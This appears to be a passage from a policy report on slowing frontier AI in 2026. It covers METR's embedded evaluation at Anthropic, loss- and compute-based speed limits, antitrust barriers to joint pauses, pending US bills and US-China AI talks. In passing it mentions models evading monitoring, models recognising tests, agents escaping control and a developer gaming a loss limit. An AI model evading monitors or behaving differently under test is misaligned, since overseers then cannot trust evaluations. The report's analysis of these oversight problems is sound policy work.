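The company is responsible for three of these layers, and only the audits involve an outsider. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also appears to set no deadlines. According to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), it creates no legally binding rules, so a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. It leaves room for legislation later. The accord therefore gives some support to Amodei's first step and almost none to his second.

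The new accord could be easier to check than the 2023 White House commitments if the auditors publish their findings. The researchers who scored the earlier commitments had to rely entirely on the companies' own disclosures.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic

Anthropic soon showed some progress on its own commitment. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess.

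METR published its first results three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them.

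This arrangement could ease the earlier worry that inspections reveal who is ahead. An inspector who sees everything but publishes only a verdict can tell rivals whether a company is complying without showing how advanced its work is. But the rivals have to trust the inspector's judgement, because they can't check the evidence themselves.

That judgement can be difficult even with very good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations. Such doubt would be a much bigger problem for a pacing agreement than for a risk report, since every member could start racing again if they believed that one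 had breached the agreement.

METR can publish a warning, but it can't make Anthropic stop, and it has access to the company because Anthropic invited it.

### A two-week wait and a late training run

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced two further acts of restraint. One was the delay of at least six weeks mentioned earlier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, identified it as a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

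The other act was a waiting period, which Anthropic called an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule targets recursive self-improvement. Without it, Anthropic could use each new model immediately to help develop the next. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so they give up only the new model's improvement over it.

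Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
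|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

The six-week training delay did worst, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods.

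Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Lifland's estimate is about right, the delay set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, so rivals should treat it as weaker evidence of good faith. The delay may still have cost the company sales, which would be more convincing evidence than the lost progress.

Amodei theorizes that such acts can spread without any agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly work for a practice like embedded evaluators, which a rival can copy at modest cost.

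Leading by example is a weaker way to spread restraint than an agreement between rivals. Amodei admits that it works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field, so a developer that slows down alone may lose some of its influence over the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. The better practices don't justify the race to superintelligence if even the best of them are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes.

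OpenAI mainly contributed information. In November it published measurements of its own progress and proposed limits that every developer could adopt. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to judge. Hassabis and Musk endorsed the September essay, senior researchers at Google and Meta signed the July statement, and the heads of all three companies went to the White House. These actions don't show whether any of the three has changed its training plans, and a company could be slowing down without announcing it.

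### Why a speed limit is hard to define

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about which measure to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. He recognised that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

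A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average, over a long text, of

−log(the probability it gave to the token that actually came next).

Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity, and lower is better for both. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means 50%.

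Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted by the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

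The companies may have little time to negotiate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a model line would cross Pachocki's window in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the old rate.

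Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

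| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Kaplan's other two objections. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

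Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a developer could game the measure. It could build a model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. The model's loss on any text containing a Z would then be infinite, so it would pass any limit while remaining extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in method.

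Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss. Developers could deal with this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that a company stores up. A developer that can't train a better model can still look for better training methods and save them for later. If someone then lifts the limit, or one company breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to where they would have been. An agreement could therefore weaken the longer it lasts, because the reward for defecting first grows with the stock of unused methods. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every proposal for slowing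 AI lets something build up. They still favour a limit on loss if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide for one.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover far more of what people fear, but each is harder to measure than loss. Tests of a finished model become less informative as models master them. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring may mislead if the model recognises it as a test, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. METR had just spent weeks inside Anthropic studying AI's contribution to research and remained significantly uncertain about it.

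Companies could limit the inputs to research instead of measuring its results. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable. Compute is easier to count than capability, but someone has to decide which work the cap covers. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how the company divides its compute, along with measures of AI-led research and of human oversight of AI agents.

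*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to work even when companies relabel their projects to escape it. The definition excludes some safety and product work, because counting everything an AI company does, though simplest, would make a cap cut safety research too. Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capabilities research, arguing that wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than letting capabilities research through.

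A cap on the compute in a single training run would be easier to write, but it could miss important models. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far below outside estimates. A cap at that level would not have affected them. The size of the error also suggests that outsiders can't reliably estimate how much compute was used to train a model.

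Each measure would also restrict some companies more than others. A limit on loss is easiest for a developer that gets most of its gains from reinforcement learning, while a cap on research compute is hardest on the company with the most compute to spare. Rivals who all sincerely want to slow down would therefore still have something to bargain over, and no limit would be in place until they agreed.

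### Who should go first, and who should decide?

David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He had a point, since Anthropic could admit evaluators or delay a training run without anyone's permission. Schulman had also written in July that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

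The dare is less fair for a joint slowdown. A company that slows down a lot on its own risks having no rival follow, and companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. The difference between the 14 days Anthropic imposed on itself and the 60 to 90 days it proposed for everyone gives a rough idea of how much restraint it thinks it can risk alone.

The political scientist Dave Karpf asked who should decide. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that society must have a say, and he presents a slowdown partly as a way to make time for public debate. His November proposals would shift a good deal of power from companies to the government. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block a model's release or even its training. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive"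 decisions, and would let states pass stronger laws in most areas.

Those proposals are a reasonable answer to Karpf's question if Congress enacts something like them. Until it does, Anthropic decides how long it waits, which evaluators it admits and what they may publish. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but would still rather the government made those calls than each company weighed the risks of its own work.

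Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the company would gain only 84 days.

By the same arithmetic, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. But progress would not stop during each wait, and Lifland's estimates of 2 to 5 months fall well short of a year. Amodei presents the 14 days as only a "first small step", and the agency in his proposal could lengthen the legal wait substantially. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique.

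Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic makes the longer wait depend on its rivals. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm. Amodei rejects stopping because he believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

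Much of their disagreement is about how rivals and governments would respond if Anthropic stopped. If its rivals carried on, the world would lose one of its more cautious developers and gain little time. If seeing a leading company give up its business persuaded governments to act, the stop could achieve far more than 84 days.

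## The law on a joint slowdown

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sell competing products, and agreements between competitors to improve their products more slowly are highly suspect under competition law. A slowdown arranged among these companies could be illegal even if they all wanted it for safety reasons.

### Why the agreement itself is the problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the parties' aims.

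*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se, but it applied the rule of reason there because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI companies would struggle to use that argument, since each can sell its models without help from the others.

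Pacing may violate antitrust law even though it would leave existing products on sale and only slow their improvement. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An American antitrust waiver would not protect companies from the Commission.

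Unlike the carmakers, who were delaying something that protected the public, AI companies would be delaying something that might endanger it. This moral difference may not matter legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that precedent, courts may consider only benefits to competition, not whether less competition would make an industry safer.

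Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A court might be persuaded, but a company's lawyers have to give their advice before any court has ruled. If they advise that a joint slowdown is legal and a court disagrees, the company faces years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general that no federal official can stop.

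The legal risk changes a payoff in the stag hunt described at the start. Suppose the expected cost of lawsuits lowers each developer's payoff from 4 to 3 when both pace by agreement. Pacing is then worth 3*p* and racing is still worth 2 + *p*, so pacing is never worth more than racing, however much the two developers trust each other.

### A test case: coordinated pausing

The most developed proposal for a joint halt is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under this proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers are notified so they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and look for safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

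Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop. Felstead's analysis suggests that they carry very different legal risks.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to its competitors | High, because a court could condemn it per se |
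| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the developers use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause hold, such as commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defectors, are also the best evidence that the companies have made an agreement. A company could reduce its legal exposure by making its promise vaguer, but its rivals would then have less reason to believe it.

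Anthropic has tried to stay on the safe side of this line. In an essay on recursive self-improvement that Felstead quotes, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if its closest rivals did the same and could prove it. This describes Anthropic's own plans, but it also invites rivals to slow down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has taken action against companies for inviting a rival to collude, even when the rival did not accept.

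### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

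The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said that joint work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

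The plaintiffs also cite an exchange between Amodei and Altman. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman had replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and Altman's as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask in public whether a safety plan is legal.

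The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. Their pledges set no limits, dates or penalties, so they are weak evidence of a conspiracy. Lehane's remark could be more damaging because it concerns what the companies were doing, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait came after the complaint, and Anthropic presented both as its own decisions.

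The plaintiffs don't say that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements control its safety. By early December the case was eleven weeks old, and federal class actions of that age have rarely got beyond arguments about whether to dismiss them. The case is therefore little evidence yet of how a court would treat a real slowdown agreement.

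### The request for an exemption

The companies' request seems to have grown. In his essay, Amodei asked for a waiver covering conversations. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers warn one another about a dangerous capability, but they would need the broader exemption to agree to stop developing it.

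Some senators had been working on the idea before Amodei raised it. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in 2026 in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress was still negotiating. Other senators were hostile, including Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law.

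The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He presented this as his personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set AI policy. The administration later made the same accusation, calling it "moat-digging" (a "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out).

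The Justice Department had not sounded encouraging before the dispute began, either. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

In mid-November the exemption was still only a proposal, and specialists mostly opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts with varied politics. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted the agencies to say more clearly what they would allow. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so this is not a representative poll. Still, one might have expected experts chosen by a business lobby to be more sympathetic to the companies.

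### Routes that need no new exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Existing law offers several ways to coordinate, though most protect preparations for a pause better than the pause itself.

**Agency review.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this option, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A favourable letter would help most with the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing, where the law is least clear. But the department can change its position later, and the letter can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general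 from suing. A waiver that an agency issued on its own authority couldn't stop them either, because only Congress can take away the right to sue.

New general guidance could also help. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones, and Felstead notes that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work.

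**Joint research and standards.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government faces only single damages, not triple. Frontier developers could use such a venture to build shared tests for dangerous capabilities. But the act does not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, except where they need to protect shared secrets.

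A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that set standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. One of the Chamber's experts thought such a body might be enough. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code.

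**Petitioning the government.** The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that rivals may campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This covers the July staff letter and any joint request for a legal speed limit. It doesn't allow the companies to agree to observe the limit while they wait for Congress.

**Government direction.** A president's encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices said that federal officials had known about and approved their buying programme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. The White House accord would therefore be a poor defence for companies that went beyond it and agreed to slow down.

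The Defense Production Act does give companies a defence against antitrust claims. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that help provide for national defence, provided the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Of the existing routes, it comes closest to covering Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement. But the act is usually used to increase production, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less. The agreement would also need the backing of a president whose administration has accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition.

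An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. This would require only a modest new law. The new exemption could cover the step in coordinated pausing where developers notify each other of a failed test. Each developer could then decide alone whether to stop.

### Would a waiver let a few companies write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the proposed arrangement "a cartel by any other name" in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and governments. Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies both writing the standards for everyone and deciding how fast the technology advances.

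Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three credit-rating agencies as reliable without publishing how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an antitrust exemption by arguing that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

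The example of the rating agencies is a stronger argument against closed lists of approved auditors than against a slowdown. Any plan that relies on outside evaluators, including METR's work at Anthropic, is at risk if the evaluators depend on the companies they grade. Publishing the qualifying criteria and letting new evaluators apply would partly address this risk. The car exemption is closer to what the AI companies want, because the car industry also used safety to justify looser competition rules.

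Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez, like them, has an interest in the outcome. The antimonopoly writers who agree with him are harder to dismiss for that reason. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a structure for safety talks between rivals until Washington provides better leadership.

A limit that applied only at the frontier would let smaller developers catch up rather than protect the leading companies from competition. Ferguson's worry fits expensive licences and audits better, because a large company can afford them more easily than a newcomer. But a slowdown could still enrich the leaders. If they all spent less on training new models and kept subscription prices the same, they would earn more without fear of losing customers to one another. And if challengers had to stop at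 the same limit, today's leaders would stay at the top.

Supporters of cooperation reply that a government can supervise the arrangement and publish its terms. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Such conditions might include an expiry date, a ban on discussing prices, a government official at every meeting, and a right for smaller companies and outsiders to comment before a limit takes effect.

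These conditions would make a secret cartel difficult, but they wouldn't fully answer Gomez. The companies would still know far more than the officials supervising them, and would probably write the first draft of the terms. Publication has limits too, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. Supervised and published terms are much better than private ones, but they leave open whether companies should set the terms at all.

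### Legislation instead of an agreement

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that rules set in advance are likely to restrain an AI oligopoly better than antitrust suits brought afterwards. Felstead, one of the Chamber's experts, reached a similar conclusion when considering safety. If Congress ordered developers to stop at certain thresholds, the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves to stop, and Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

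A statute could also remove the need for trust between developers. Suppose the government fines any developer that races, whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, a fine of more than 2 points makes pacing the better choice even for a developer that is sure its rival will race. If the government catches only half of violations, the fine must be more than 4 points. The plan then depends on one state's ability to detect violations and its willingness to punish them.

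*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further.

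| Proposal | Distinctive powers | How it could slow development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | By blocking a particular model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | By delaying or refusing a release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | By limiting how fast capabilities grow |
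| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits; a Department of Artificial Intelligence | By pausing advanced development |

Of the three Commerce Department proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would create a power to set a speed limit. It would also legally require embedded evaluators, Amodei's first step. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, well beyond the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning. The MONITOR Act's main power, approval before release, could also come too late, because recursive self-improvement happens inside the company. A developer can use a new model to develop its successor before seeking approval to release it.

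All three would give new powers to the department that sent Anthropic the unpublished letter in June. That episode is a fair reason to worry about how officials would use a power to block models, and a good argument for writing deadlines, a duty to publish reasons and a right of appeal into the law. But the government didn't need a new statute to send that letter, so declining to legislate doesn't keep the state out of these decisions.

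The ban has the widest reach and attracts the sharpest criticism. A November article in the libertarian magazine Reason was titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill's weak point is its list of precursors. By most definitions, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a ban on it alone would leave current products untouched. But current models already show some of the usual precursors, such as doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. If the list covers only abilities far beyond today's models, the ban may come too late, but if it covers abilities that models already have, it outlaws systems that very many people use.

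Casar's more recent priority is narrower. In November he said the next Congress should take up a ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban would regulate a way of doing research and could leave existing products on the market. But a regulator would have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, and METR found the amount of help hard to measure even from inside Anthropic.

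None of the four proposals was law in early December. Sanders was still urging a pause and a ban in the Senate that month and called AI a "national emergency", as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far, and the party has mostly followed Trump in opposing AI regulation.

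Even a strong statute would bind only developers subject to American law. It could end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it couldn't require a company in China to stop training.

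## The United States and China in 2026

The Chinese government could order its companies to stop training AI models, but it has little reason to while American companies continue. A limit covering both countries therefore needs a deal between the two governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their meetings are the best evidence so far of what the two governments will accept.

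### What experts expected in September

In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed.

Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay called for a slowdown. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) asked specialists what to expect. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought any agreement was "a long way" off, because the two countries did not yet agree on the role of government or on which models to test and how. George Chen of The Asia Group, another advisory firm, expected the leaders to discuss a promise not to weaponise AI.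 He also expected them to discuss how to stop criminals and other non-state groups from using models to attack banks or infrastructure, which neither country wants.

The specialists were right that there would be no slowdown. Triolo was too pessimistic about smaller agreements, since the governments announced two eleven days after the article appeared.

### A dialogue and a warning channel

Vice-Premier He Lifeng laid the groundwork with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The mechanism was already in its eighth round, so the officials were used to meeting. But they also negotiate tariffs, and they may not be the best people to judge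 whether a model has got out of control.

Both governments published results on 26 September, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its main provision is a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's foreign ministry listed the same two items in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

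The two governments agree on the substance but use somewhat different terms. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials have mostly continued to call it artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless, but it shows that each government describes the same meeting for its own audience. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, had noticed this in May, when both sides claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

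The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but nobody has publicly defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident threatens national security, and China does not want the United States to decide alone. For example, it is hard to say whether an American official would have had to tell Beijing about the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

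The same commentary links the channel to a near miss. CNN reported that in the spring, American military analysts used an AI chatbot that produced a report wrongly stating that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Forces were already preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the leaders had agreed to hold AI talks in May and neither government has linked the two events. A warning channel also depends on a government knowing that its system has made an error, and the Americans did not know. A line to Beijing would have helped only if they had used it to ask about the ship.

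### The November round

In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control, and an emergency line, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives a Chinese view of the agenda. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told it that the governments had left specifics to November because time was short. It listed three aims:

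1. agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control;
2. settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if it doesn't;
3. place AI within wider exchanges in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

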